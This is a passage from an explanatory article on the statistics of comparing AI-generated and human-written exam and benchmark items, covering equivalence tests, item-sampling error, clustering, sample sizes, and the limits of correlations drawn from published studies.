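| Ordinary test | p = 0.083 | p = 0.005 |
| 90% interval | −4.6 to −0.2 | −4.6 to −1.2 |
| Equivalence within 5 points | Pass (p = 0.027) | Pass (p = 0.022) |
| Equivalence within 4 points | Fail (p = 0.12) | Fail (p = 0.14) |

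For all randomized students, the standard error is √(9.0²/127 + 12.3²/131) = 1.34. With a margin of five points, the two statistics are t₁ = (−2.4 + 5) / 1.34 = 1.94 and t₂ = (−2.4 − 5) / 1.34 = −5.5. The overall p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values, which is 0.027, from t₁. With a margin of four points, t₁ falls to 1.19 and the p-value rises to 0.12.

The trial did not specify a margin, so the margins of four and five points are only illustrations. On this 112-question exam, five points is between five and six questions.

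Removing ten of the 258 students changes the ordinary test from non-significant to clearly significant. Anyone who judges a match by significance would conclude that the exams match in the first analysis and differ in the second. The equivalence verdicts do not change, because the far end of the interval is 4.6 points below zero in both. The two analyses and two margins produce all four possible results. With all students, the result is "not significant and equivalent" at five points and "neither" at four. With only the engaged students, it is "different and equivalent" at five and "different and not equivalent" at four.

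The 90% interval in the first column excludes zero even though the difference is not significant, because the ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level corresponds to a 95% interval, which is wider and includes zero. At the stricter level in EMA's draft, which also uses a 95% interval, the rounded figures are not precise enough to determine the result for the five-point margin. The interval's lower end is about 5.0 points below zero for all students and 4.9 for the engaged ones.

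The intervals apply only to these questions and leave out the uncertainty from item sampling, which may be larger. The overall average also hides large gaps on some themes. Each exam had 14 questions on each of eight themes. Among all randomized students, scores on the heart murmur questions were 64.5% for the AI-written exam and 79.0% for the human-written one. On nutrient absorption, the AI-written questions were easier, with scores of 79.9% against 69.9%. The observed gap exceeded five points in four of the eight themes, so the exams would fail a five-point equivalence test on each of those themes.

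The supplement nevertheless describes the theme-level differences as having limited practical importance, because none exceeds about a third of a standard deviation. That standard deviation is for single right-or-wrong answers, which vary far more than exam scores, so a gap of 14.5 percentage points becomes a d of only 0.33. An equivalence margin in percentage points would have avoided making the gap look small.

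The claim that the students found the two exams comparable also needs correcting. According to the abstract, all the p-values for their ratings were above 0.05. In the supplement's table for all randomized students, four of the nine p-values are below 0.05, and all four favour the human-written exam. For example, students rated the AI-written exam about 0.6 points lower on a ten-point scale for helping them find gaps in their knowledge. These differences may well be too small to matter, but the researchers would need a margin to show that.

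### Careless test-takers

A mock exam does not count towards a grade, so some students will rush through it. Their answers depend little on the quality of the questions, which shrinks the average difference between the exams and makes the scores more variable.

In an invented example, 130 students take each exam. Among students who take the exam seriously, scores have a standard deviation of 9 points and average 6 points lower on the AI-written exam. If every student takes the exam seriously, the difference will almost certainly be statistically significant, with a typical p-value far below 0.001. If a fifth of the students instead guess every answer and score about 20% on either exam, the expected difference falls to 4.8 points and the standard deviation rises to about 23. A study that observed this difference would have a p-value of about 0.09, and researchers who treat a non-significant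 difference as evidence of equivalence would report that the exams match.

An equivalence test with a margin of five points would be much less likely to pass the exams wrongly. The smaller difference helps them pass, since 4.8 is just inside the margin, but the extra noise widens the interval and makes them fail. The study would need about 70,000 students per exam to have even a 50% chance of passing. Carelessness is more likely to cause a false pass when it reduces the difference without adding much noise. For example, if a formatting fault makes every language model lose the same answers on both sets of items, the sets will look more alike and the scores may be no more variable.

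AHEAD excluded four students from the AI-written exam and six from the human-written one. Its criteria included a minimum of 35 minutes for the exam and surveys, which together took 140 minutes on average. The published averages imply that the excluded students scored just under 50%, compared with 72–75% for the others. Including them reduced the difference between the exams from 2.9 to 2.4 points and raised the standard error from 1.04 to 1.34. Either change alone would have left the difference significant, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03 respectively, but together they made it non-significant.

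The difference fell mostly because, by chance, more of the low scorers were in the human-written group. If six had been in the AI-written group and four in the human-written group, the difference would have risen to about 3.1 points. The increase in noise was much more predictable.

Medical statisticians have argued for decades about which participants to include in a trial's analysis. An intention-to-treat analysis includes everyone in their randomly assigned group, while a per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the study plan. In an ordinary trial, intention-to-treat is the cautious choice because people who don't follow the plan usually make a new treatment look less effective, but in an equivalence trial they can make two treatments look more alike.

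ICH's E9 guideline on trial statistics warns that including everyone is "generally not conservative" in equivalence and non-inferiority trials. It recommends planning both analyses so that researchers can discuss any differences between them. It also says that concluding equivalence from a non-significant difference is inappropriate. AHEAD reported both analyses, but the one that found no significant difference was its primary analysis, which included everyone.

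CONSORT, a set of reporting standards for clinical trials, has an extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials. As Rehal and colleagues summarize it, the 2006 version recommends analysing all participants (intention-to-treat), but notes that a second analysis may protect against false claims of equivalence and that conclusions deserve more confidence when the two analyses agree. The updated version, announced in EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013), asks researchers to state which analysis their conclusions rest on and whether the two agree. Of the 168 trials that Rehal and colleagues reviewed, 39% reported only one analysis, most often intention-to-treat.

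Per-protocol analysis has its own problems, because it discards people after random assignment. If one exam is more confusing than the other, more of its weaker students may give up, and excluding them will make that exam look easier than it is. Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non Inferiority Trials*, add that a per-protocol analysis does not estimate any well-defined effect and can raise or lower the risk of falsely claiming non-inferiority. EMA's draft now advises including all randomized patients in most cases and avoiding per-protocol analysis as a default, whereas its 2000 guidance gave the two analyses equal importance.

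The newer approach is to first define the estimand, the exact effect the study should estimate, including how to handle people who depart from the plan. An addendum to E9 allows researchers to choose an estimand that is sensitive to differences between treatments. For an exam, one estimand is the difference among everyone who sits a voluntary mock exam, including those who rush. Another is the difference if every student worked through the questions properly. A school that wants to use the items in graded exams needs the second, since few students rush through graded exams. AHEAD's 2.9 points is therefore probably the better guide.

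Investigators should write the rule for excluding students into the plan before the exam, and someone who does not know which exam each student took should apply it. The AHEAD supplement calls its 35-minute limit pre-specified. But the researchers registered the trial only in March 2026, more than a year after it began, and the registry's exclusion criteria do not include a time limit. Because only ten of 258 students were excluded, this matters much less for the equivalence verdicts than for the significance test. A cautious investigator would claim equivalence only if the items pass in both analyses.

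### Non-inferiority for discrimination

A non-inferiority test of discrimination uses only the first of the two statistics, t₁ = (d + Δ) / SE. The AI-written items pass at the 5% level when the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for d is above −Δ.

Among all randomized students in AHEAD, average discrimination was 0.19 for the AI-written items and 0.25 for the human-written ones (p = 0.002). The bootstrap intervals for the two averages imply a standard error of about 0.02 for the difference. With an illustrative margin of 0.05, t₁ is (−0.06 + 0.05) / 0.02 = −0.5 and the p-value is about 0.7. The 90% interval runs from about −0.09 to −0.03, so the items fail the equivalence test. They would fail with any standard error, because the observed difference is larger than the margin. The interval does not show that the true difference exceeds 0.05, but the AI-written items clearly discriminated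 less well.

Without the ten excluded students, the averages were 0.17 for the AI-written items and 0.21 for the human-written ones (p = 0.030). The interval runs from about −0.08 to just below zero, so the items again fail the equivalence test. Knight and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction in a paediatrics exam in Australia, where 56% of the AI-written items fell below the study's minimum of 0.20, compared with 26% of the human-written ones.

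Here the careless students made the exams look less alike. An exam's average discrimination index equals the gap between the average scores of its highest and lowest scorers. A few very low scores widen that gap, and the human-written exam had more of them. The same relationship explains the result among engaged students, whose scores varied less on ChatGPT's exam. If scores are roughly normal and each group contains 27% of the students, the published standard deviations of 7.1 points for ChatGPT's exam and 9.1 for the human-written one would produce average indices of about 0.17 and 0.22, almost exactly what the trial found.

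The abstract describes the difference in discrimination as slight and the effect size as small. But the supplement reports an effect size of 0.31 for all randomized students, which is moderate by its own thresholds (0.10 for small, 0.30 for moderate). Average discrimination was 0.19 instead of 0.25, about a quarter lower. That may be acceptable in a practice exam that takes a fifth of the time to write, but it is hard to reconcile with "psychometrically comparable".

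## Sampling items and test-takers, and how many are needed

The standard errors calculated for the AHEAD trial allow for variation between students but not between items. A second set of 112 items from ChatGPT, or from the human writers, would not have had exactly the same average difficulty as the first. A claim about AI-written items in general has to allow for variation in both students and items.

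### What the claim extends to

A sampling unit is anything an investigator draws from the wider population that a claim is meant to cover. Test-takers and items are both sampling units. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. A model's score is then an estimate of an underlying skill, and the standard error measures how much the score might have differed with other questions.

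Generated items often have a third sampling unit, the generation run, which is one conversation with the model or one batch of output. The prompt can be a fourth. Data from a study with a single prompt can't be used to estimate how much the items would change with another prompt, so the claim should cover only items that this model writes with this prompt. Human writers and source passages are also sampling units if the claim extends to other writers and passages.

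When people or models grade the answers, differences between graders also add error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyzed 141 safety items graded by a panel of three judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%, while the wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. In that case, adding judges would reduce the error more than adding items. Multiple-choice items with a fixed key avoid this problem.

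An exam board that will reuse exactly the same 112 questions can treat them as fixed and account only for the sampling of students, but it can't extend the result to questions that ChatGPT writes later.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about whether to treat test items as a sample since *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticized how they analyzed language experiments. Suppose an experimenter measures how quickly people recognize 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The usual analysis averaged each person's times for the nouns and for the verbs, then tested the difference across people. But any two lists of 20 words will differ a little, even if nouns and verbs are equally easy in general. With enough participants, that accidental difference becomes statistically significant, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that nouns and verbs differ in general,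 when the result applies only to those 40 words.

Clark's remedy was to test the difference against variation among people and among words together. His simplest statistic, min F′, combines F₁ from an analysis by participants with F₂ from an analysis by items:

min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

For a simple difference between two averages, this is the same as adding the squares of the two standard errors. In *More on the Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found by simulation that, in extreme cases, either analysis alone could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that min F′ is too cautious when items vary little.

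Researchers now usually fit one model with crossed random effects, so called because every test-taker can meet every item and both vary at random. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out such models for a wide range of designs. When everyone answers both item pools, test-taker i's score on item j is

y = μ + βs + Pᵢ + Gᵢs + Tⱼ + e

where s is ½ for an AI-written item and −½ for a human-written one. The overall average is μ, and β is the difference an equivalence test is about. The other terms vary at random.

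| Term | What its variance measures |
|---|---|
| P (test-taker) | How much test-takers differ in their average scores |
| G (test-taker by source) | How much the gap between AI-written and human-written items differs from one test-taker to another |
| T (item) | How much items from the same source differ in difficulty |
| e (residual) | Everything else, such as lucky guesses, slips, and particular test-takers finding particular items unusually easy or hard |

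(The model treats right-or-wrong scores as if they were continuous. A logistic version is more accurate for very easy or very hard items, but its margin has to be on the log-odds scale.)

With p test-takers and n items in each pool, the squared standard error of the difference is

SE² = σ_G²/p + 2σ_T²/n + 2σ_e²/(pn)

The test-taker variance drops out because each person answers items from both sources. Adding test-takers shrinks the first and third terms but not the second, which depends only on the number of items. Judd and colleagues show that the power to detect a difference can therefore level off well below 100%, however many people take part. They cite a meta-analysis in which the average study had 80 participants respond to only 12 people or objects.

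The G term is easy to leave out. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random Effects Structure for Confirmatory Hypothesis Testing*, found that models can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates if they let people differ in their average but not in their response to the experimental condition. A standard error that is too small makes the interval too narrow, which produces false differences in a difference test and false matches in an equivalence test.

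If item difficulty in AHEAD has a standard deviation of 0.20 in each exam, the choice of 112 items for each exam adds a standard error of 0.20 × √(1/112 + 1/112) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, twice the 1.34 points that come from the students. The combined standard error is √(1.34² + 2.67²) = 2.99 points, so the observed difference of −2.4 points has a 90% interval from about −7.3 to 2.5. The exams therefore fail the equivalence test with a five-point margin, which they passed when only the students counted as a sample. If the true difference were exactly five points, an analysis that used 1.34 as the standard error would wrongly pass the exams about 23% of the time instead of 5%.

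The trial's results by theme offer a rough check on the assumed 0.20. Each theme had 14 questions per exam, so if that value is right, item sampling alone would give each theme's gap a standard error of 7.6 points. With an overall difference of −2.4, about four of the eight themes should show a gap of more than five points in either direction, and four did. The large gaps on heart murmurs and nutrient absorption may therefore reflect the particular questions more than any general weakness or strength of ChatGPT.

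The interval from −7.3 to 2.5 is probably somewhat too wide, because both teams wrote questions for the same learning objectives, and some objectives are harder than others whoever writes the question. If the difficulties of two questions on the same objective correlate at 0.5, the interval narrows to about −6.2 to 1.4. The correlation would have to reach about 0.9 for the exams to pass the equivalence test with a five-point margin. *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* (Raaijmakers et al., 1999) criticizes common misconceptions about Clark's critique. One mistake to avoid is treating carefully matched items as independent draws, but matching removes only the variation that the two items in a pair share.

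### Items that are not independent

The calculation so far treats each item as a separate draw from its source. Five questions about one passage are not five separate draws, since a difficult passage makes all of them harder. The same applies to questions from one template or one generation run. Statisticians call such groups clusters, and the intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the items within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than items from different clusters and 1 if they all have the same difficulty. For n items in clusters of equal size m, the effective sample size is

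n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a model writes 300 items, ten from each of 30 passages, and ρ is 0.2. The effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 107. Writing more items about the same passages helps less and less, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of passages divided by ρ, which is 150 here. Adding another 30 passages with ten items each would double the effective sample size to 214.

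Miller calculated standard errors with and without this correction for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters, the corrected error was 3.05 times as large, which implies an effective sample of about 1,030 questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large, which reduces the effective sample from 2,500 questions to about 700. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Researchers therefore have to estimate the extent of clustering from data.

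Ignoring clustering seems to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small, so the true errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. Clustering is only one possible cause of this understatement. The *Calibrated Instrument* study asks each question in several paraphrases and handles the clustering by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. An investigator comparing item pools can similarly bootstrap whole passages or runs.

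Avoiding large clusters is better still. Ruiz-Mendoza and Pedroza-Zúñiga (2025, *Rasch-Based Comparison of Items Created With and Without Generative AI*) used a separate ChatGPT conversation for each item on a Mexican university entrance exam, because they found that errors built up in long conversations. This also stops one item from influencing the next, although items from the same specification may still resemble each other. Items by the same human writer form clusters too. In the Hong Kong exam, with about four questions per writer, a ρ of 0.1 would make the experts' 100 questions equivalent to about 78 independent ones.

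If both pools use the same passages, much of the effect of clustering on the comparison cancels out, because a difficult passage affects both averages. A developer who generates questions from documents should therefore give the same documents to the human writers.

### How many items

Sample sizes for an equivalence test depend on the margin Δ and on the true difference, which the investigator has to assume. Two pools of n independent items each pass when the observed difference d lies between −(Δ − 1.645 × SE) and Δ − 1.645 × SE. If the true difference is zero, 80% power means that d falls in that range 80% of the time.

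Since d is equally likely to be too high or too low, the remaining 20% splits into 10% on each side. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.282 standard errors 10% of the time, so the upper limit has to be 1.282 standard errors above zero:

Δ − 1.645 × SE = 1.282 × SE

This gives SE = Δ / (1.645 + 1.282). With the same standard deviation in both pools, SE is also SD × √(2/n), and solving for n gives

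n = 2 × SD² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / Δ²

With a standard deviation of 0.20 and a margin of 0.05, each pool needs about 274 items (n = 2 × 0.04 × 8.57 / 0.0025).

The formula uses 1.282, rather than the 0.842 that researchers may expect from ordinary power calculations, because TOST requires both tests to succeed. A normal variable falls below 0.842 standard errors 80% of the time, so 0.842 would be right if only one test had to succeed, as in a non-inferiority test. With 0.842 the formula gives 198 items, but each of the two tests then fails 20% of the time, and the pools pass only 60% of the time.

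A true difference of exactly zero is also optimistic. As the true difference approaches the margin, the required number of items rises steeply.

| True difference | Items per pool for 80% power (margin 0.05, SD 0.20) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 274 |
| 0.01 | about 320 |
| 0.02 | about 550 |
| 0.03 | about 1,240 |
| 0.04 | about 4,950 |
| 0.05 | impossible |

When the true difference is 0.02 or more, nearly all the failures are on one side, so the sample-size formula uses 0.842, with Δ minus the true difference in place of Δ. A developer who expects the AI-written items to be two points easier and collects 274 items per pool has only about a 54% chance of passing. At a true difference of 0.05, the pools should fail, and they pass at most 5% of the time however large the study is.

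The margin matters just as much, because halving it quadruples the number of items needed. If the true difference is zero, a margin of 0.10 requires only 69 items per pool. In the earlier example, a margin of 0.008 would keep an exam's failure rate within two percentage points, and that margin requires about 10,700 items per pool.

When the items' standard deviation is 0.20, small pools cannot pass even if their averages are equal, as the earlier example with 50 items showed. With 15 items in each pool, about the size of the anaesthesiology study, the standard error is 0.20 × √(2/15) = 0.073, and the 90% interval extends 0.12 on either side of the observed difference, more than twice the margin of 0.05. Pools of that size could pass only if the standard deviation were below about 0.08. At 0.20, each pool needs at least 88 items, and pools of 88 would pass only if their averages were almost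 exactly equal.

The standard deviation of 0.20 is a reasonable planning value for exams, since the intervals calculated earlier for the St Andrews, Cologne and Hong Kong studies all imply about 0.21. But the difficulties of the 28 ChatGPT items listed by Ruiz-Mendoza and Pedroza-Zúñiga have a standard deviation of only about 0.114, for which 90 items per pool would be enough. A benchmark with many items that nearly every model gets right and many that nearly every model gets wrong could have a standard deviation of 0.35 and need 840 items per pool. A pilot study or an earlier version of the test is the best guide to the standard deviation, and the investigator should round the estimate upwards.

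Sample-size rules from other fields can mislead here. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people responding to 40 words. But 40 items per pool could not pass the equivalence test above. The total number of observations is also a poor guide, because 400 students answering the same four items produce 1,600 answers but far less information about the item pool.

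### Four designs compared

The investigator also has to decide who answers which items. The table compares four designs, each with 200 test-takers and 100 items per pool. In this invented example, the standard deviations are 0.10 for test-takers' abilities, 0.04 for how the gap between sources varies across test-takers, 0.20 for items and 0.42 for the noise in a single answer. The last column shows the smallest equivalence margin at which the pools could pass if their observed averages were equal.

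| Design | Standard error | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of 100, one pool each | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Separate groups linked by 40 shared items | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Everyone answers both pools | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| Everyone answers both pools, items in matched pairs (correlation 0.5) | 0.021 | 0.034 |

Item sampling accounts for 0.028 of the standard error in the first three designs. Recruiting thousands more test-takers would therefore barely improve them.

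In the AHEAD design, separate groups answer the AI-written and human-written items. Each person answers fewer items, and no test-taker can compare the two kinds. Differences in ability between the groups add noise, and without random assignment they also bias the result.

*Everyone answers both pools.* Each test-taker serves as their own comparison, so a strong group of students raises both averages. The test is longer, though, and order can matter if one pool comes first. Mixing the questions in one paper solves the order problem. The English exam board AQA did this with a biology practice paper for 203 students, according to *New AQA research examines whether AI can write high-stakes exam questions*.

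In a *matched-pairs design*, both sources write an item for each topic or learning objective, and the investigator analyzes the differences within pairs. If the difficulties in a pair have correlation r, the required number of items per pool is multiplied by 1 − r. At a correlation of 0.5, 137 pairs are enough where an unmatched design needs 274 items per pool. This is the only one of the four designs that reduces item-sampling error without more items. The investigator has to fix the pairs before seeing any answers, because otherwise they could choose pairs that agree.

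The Singapore study combined the last two designs, pairing its questions by topic. The interval given earlier, from 2.6 to 1.3 marks lower on the AI-assisted set, accounts only for the sampling of doctors. If item difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.20 and doesn't depend on topic, accounting for the sampling of questions as well widens the interval to between 4.6 marks lower and 0.7 marks higher. If difficulty does depend on topic, the pairing would narrow this interval by an unknown amount. The study shows that the doctors found those particular AI-assisted questions harder, but it is much weaker evidence that another 30 AI-assisted questions would also be harder.

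*Linking by item response theory.* Sometimes different groups have to answer different items and random assignment is impossible, for instance when the groups sit an exam in different years. Item response theory can still put all the items on one scale if the groups share some items, called anchors. Suppose each analysis sets its own group's average ability to zero. The anchors have an average difficulty b of 0.2 in the first group and −0.1 in the second. The same items look easier to the second group, so that group is 0.3 units more able, and the analyst adds 0.3 to the b of every item it answered. (If the two groups' abilities also differ in spread, the scale needs stretching as well.)

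Anchors have to work the same way in both groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied the method to language models answering translated benchmarks. Its anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. That is sensible when nobody knows which translations are faithful, but an item can look stable by chance, so using separate data to choose the anchors is safer.

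Bhandari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Psychometric Properties of ChatGPT-Generated Questions*, used linking to compare algebra questions written by ChatGPT with questions from a free online textbook. ChatGPT wrote its questions from the summary of one textbook lesson. The 207 respondents answered questions from both pools, and the researchers compared 15 items from each. They found no significant difference in either difficulty or discrimination, and concluded that generative AI can produce algebra items "of similar quality to existing textbook questions".

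The study's two item pools seemed to measure a single ability when tested together. The researchers also labelled the learning objectives, and ChatGPT's items matched those of the intended lesson more closely (a similarity of 0.97) than those of the lessons before and after it (0.69 and 0.62). This is good evidence that the items covered the right material.

A comparison of 15 items with 15 is not good evidence of equal difficulty, because its 90% interval extends about 0.62 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference, whatever the scale. Linking does not change this, because it corrects for differences between groups of people, not for the choice of items. *Evaluating ChatGPT-generated Textbook Questions using IRT*, a workshop abstract on the same study, gives average discriminations of 1.92 for ChatGPT and 1.54 for the textbook, a gap of 25% that the later abstract reports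 as non-significant. All of ChatGPT's items came from one lesson, so a claim about algebra in general would rest on a sample of one lesson.

The Mexican study had an even greater imbalance between test-takers and items. It embedded ChatGPT's items in six versions of an exam, each with 36 anchor items, and 2,263 people took it. But the comparison with human-written items covered only nine items from each source, on two topics. The average difficulty was 0.55 for ChatGPT's items and 0.46 for the human-written ones, and Ruiz-Mendoza and Pedroza-Zúñiga interpret higher values as harder. The published t statistic implies a 90% interval for the difference from about 0.02 to 0.17. They call the two sets comparable on discrimination, where the averages were 1.12 and 0.92 and the interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.51. Ten times as many test-takers would hardly have narrowed either interval.

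### When nobody can answer that many items

An exam of 550 questions is too long for one student. Judd and colleagues suggest dividing the items among groups of participants, which works very well with item pools. A study with 280 items from each source could split them into ten booklets, each with 28 AI-written and 28 human-written items. If 30 students answer each booklet, the study needs 300 students, who each answer 56 questions. With the standard deviations from the table above, the standard error is about 0.018. If all 300 students answered the same 56 questions, the standard error would be 0.054, three times as large, with the same number of students and answers.

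The booklet study would have about 73% power at a margin of 0.05 when the true difference is zero. This is slightly less than the formula gives, because with 30 students per item, each difficulty estimate is somewhat noisy. The study would measure the discrimination of individual items poorly, since that requires many more answers per item.

Language models don't get tired, so they can answer every item in both pools, several times if necessary. Repeated answers reduce the noise from a model answering the same question differently each time, but not the variation between questions. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

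The sample of models may then be the one that is too small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested a handful of models on four benchmarks under four sets of conditions. About 59% of the random variance came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and badly on another. With so few models, its estimate of how reliably their positions would carry over to other benchmarks and conditions was imprecise, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. A study that compares item pools using eight models has a similar problem. If the gap between AI-written and human-written items has a standard deviation of 0.04 across models, sampling eight models adds a standard error of 0.014, nearly as much as the 0.017 from 274 items per pool. Power at a true difference of zero then falls from 80% to below 50%. The developer can test more models or restrict the claim to those eight.

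## Testing whether language models score and rank the same

A developer who says that a generated benchmark can replace a human-written one may mean that language models get the same scores on both, rank in the same order, or have the same gaps between their scores. None of these guarantees the others, as this invented example with three generated sets shows (scores are percentages of correct answers).

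| Model | Human-written set | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 65 | 74 | 78 |
| B | 77 | 62 | 73 | 79 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 70 | 60 |
| Correlation with the human-written set | | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Set 1 lowers every score by 15 points but keeps the gaps between models the same. Set 2 keeps the order and the average score, but A's lead over C falls from 20 points to 4. On set 3, every score is within two points of the original, but A and B swap ranks. A company that will only deploy a model scoring above 75% needs the scores to match. Someone who wants the best model needs the order to match, and someone deciding whether a better model is worth its higher price needs the gaps to match.

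All three correlations are at least 0.98 because correlation only measures how close the points lie to some upward-sloping straight line. That line can be in the wrong place, as with set 1, or have the wrong slope, as with set 2. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the scores agree, but it is the main evidence in several studies of generated benchmarks.

### What the published correlations show

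The eight models in *YourBench* finished in the same order on the original and the generated MMLU questions. Their average scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.96. (The main text refers to seven averages, but the appendix lists eight models.) Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation was only 0.38.

The lower correlation comes in large part from differences between subjects. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, scored 91% on the original social science questions and 52% on the generated ones, while in virology it scored 56% on the original questions and 65% on the generated ones. These uneven shifts lower the overall correlation even if the models keep their order within each subject. In social science alone, the correlation across the eight models is 0.99.

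The gaps between models' scores matched much less closely. Qwen2.5 72B's lead over Llama 2 7B fell from 33 points to 18 in social science and rose from 14 to 27 in virology. The evidence in *YourBench* supports a claim about the order of the average scores, but not about the scores or the gaps in a particular subject.

Even the correlation of 0.96 is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0.85 to 0.99. The usual method for calculating this interval transforms the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is 2.01 and the standard error is 0.45, so the 90% interval for z runs from 1.27 to 2.74, which gives the interval for r when converted back. With seven models instead of eight, the lower end would be 0.83.

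That calculation treats the models as independent draws, but all eight belong to the Qwen or Llama families. Models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so eight related models provide less information than eight unrelated ones. If they provided only as much information as five independent models, the lower end would drop to about 0.69.

The correlation also depends on how widely the models range in ability. Suppose each model's score on the generated set equals its human-written score plus a shift common to all models, plus a remainder of its own with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the human-written scores have a standard deviation of s, the correlation is s / √(s² + 4²). It is 0.97 for a mixture of weak and strong models with s = 15, but 0.60 for a group of close competitors with s = 3, even though the remainders are equally large in both cases. Two models three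 points apart on the human-written set would change places about 30% of the time, while two models 20 points apart almost never would. People usually need a benchmark to choose between close competitors, and a high correlation over a wide range of ability is little evidence that the two sets rank such models the same way.

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) tested more generators. The researchers took 100 samples from each of 12 question-answering datasets with human-written questions about short passages, and had language models write new questions from the same passages. Thirteen models then answered both sets. For multiple-choice questions from a mixture of five generators, the correlation between the two sets was 0.91 for the models' ranks and 0.74 for their accuracies.

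The rank correlation uses each model's average over all the datasets, so differences between datasets can cancel out. The accuracy correlation treats every combination of model and dataset as a separate point, as does the 0.38 in *YourBench*. If we again treat the models as independent, a rough 90% interval for the rank correlation is 0.75 to 0.97.

Rank correlations for multiple-choice questions depended heavily on which model wrote the questions, ranging from 0.25 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that all the models tested scored close to 100%, and the accuracy correlation was only 0.28. Its questions were unusually long, and Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail helped models find the answer.

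With open-ended questions and the same mixture of generators, the rank correlation fell to 0.61, while the accuracy correlation stayed about the same at 0.72. Majurski and Matuszek write that their findings do not depend on the question format, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in rank correlation.

Llama 4 Maverick also helped write the human-written questions in this study. It rewrote most of them so that they made sense without the passage, and supplied wrong options. Of the generators, it also produced the multiple-choice questions that best matched the human-written ones, so a shared style may account for some of the agreement. This is less of a concern because the results were nearly the same when two other models did the rewriting.

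Majurski and Matuszek also had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b write questions from free textbooks on six MMLU-Pro subjects. The rank correlation with the original benchmark was 0.83 and the accuracy correlation was 0.78. These correlations are fairly impressive given that nobody matched the topics of individual questions. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 of the questions by hand and found nine that were not completely correct. They say the method is not yet suitable for evaluating the most capable models, whose scores people often most want to compare.

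### A direct comparison with less agreement

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, looked more closely at what changes when a model replaces human writers. They recreated parts of two reading benchmarks that crowdworkers had written from Wikipedia passages. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as how much more one painting sold for than another. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what follows from a negated statement. Both also include edited passages or questions to test whether a model still answers correctly after a small change.

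GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions and edits. The instructions given to the original crowdworkers worked badly as prompts, so Gill and colleagues wrote their own and revised them over several rounds. In each round, one researcher checked 16 outputs. With the final prompts, the model generated eight questions per passage, and further model calls filtered them. In larger samples, the same researcher judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid.

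Sixteen researchers in natural language processing then compared generated and human-written items, shown in random order. They judged 20 of 31 generated CondaQA questions valid, against 18 of 31 human-written ones. For DROP, they judged 26 of 32 generated questions valid, against 25 of 32 human-written ones. They also chose which question followed the guidelines better. For CondaQA, they chose the generated question 11 times and the human-written one 10 times. For DROP, they chose the generated question 8 times and the human-written one 6 times. The remaining cases were ties. For edits to DROP questions, they preferred the human versions, 11 to 6.

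Gill and colleagues conclude that the researchers generally preferred the generated edits and often preferred the generated questions, but the counts for questions are nearly even. The preference looks stronger in a second analysis that includes only cases where the generated item was valid, but this analysis favours the model because the human-written item did not have to be valid too.

The researchers then compared scores, using only generated items that one of them had judged valid and for which at least two of three crowdworkers gave the same answer, so faulty items are unlikely to explain the results. This left between 44 and 66 generated items for each comparison. The table gives scores on the main questions. DROP scores give partial credit for overlapping words, and CondaQA scores are the percentage correct.

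| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

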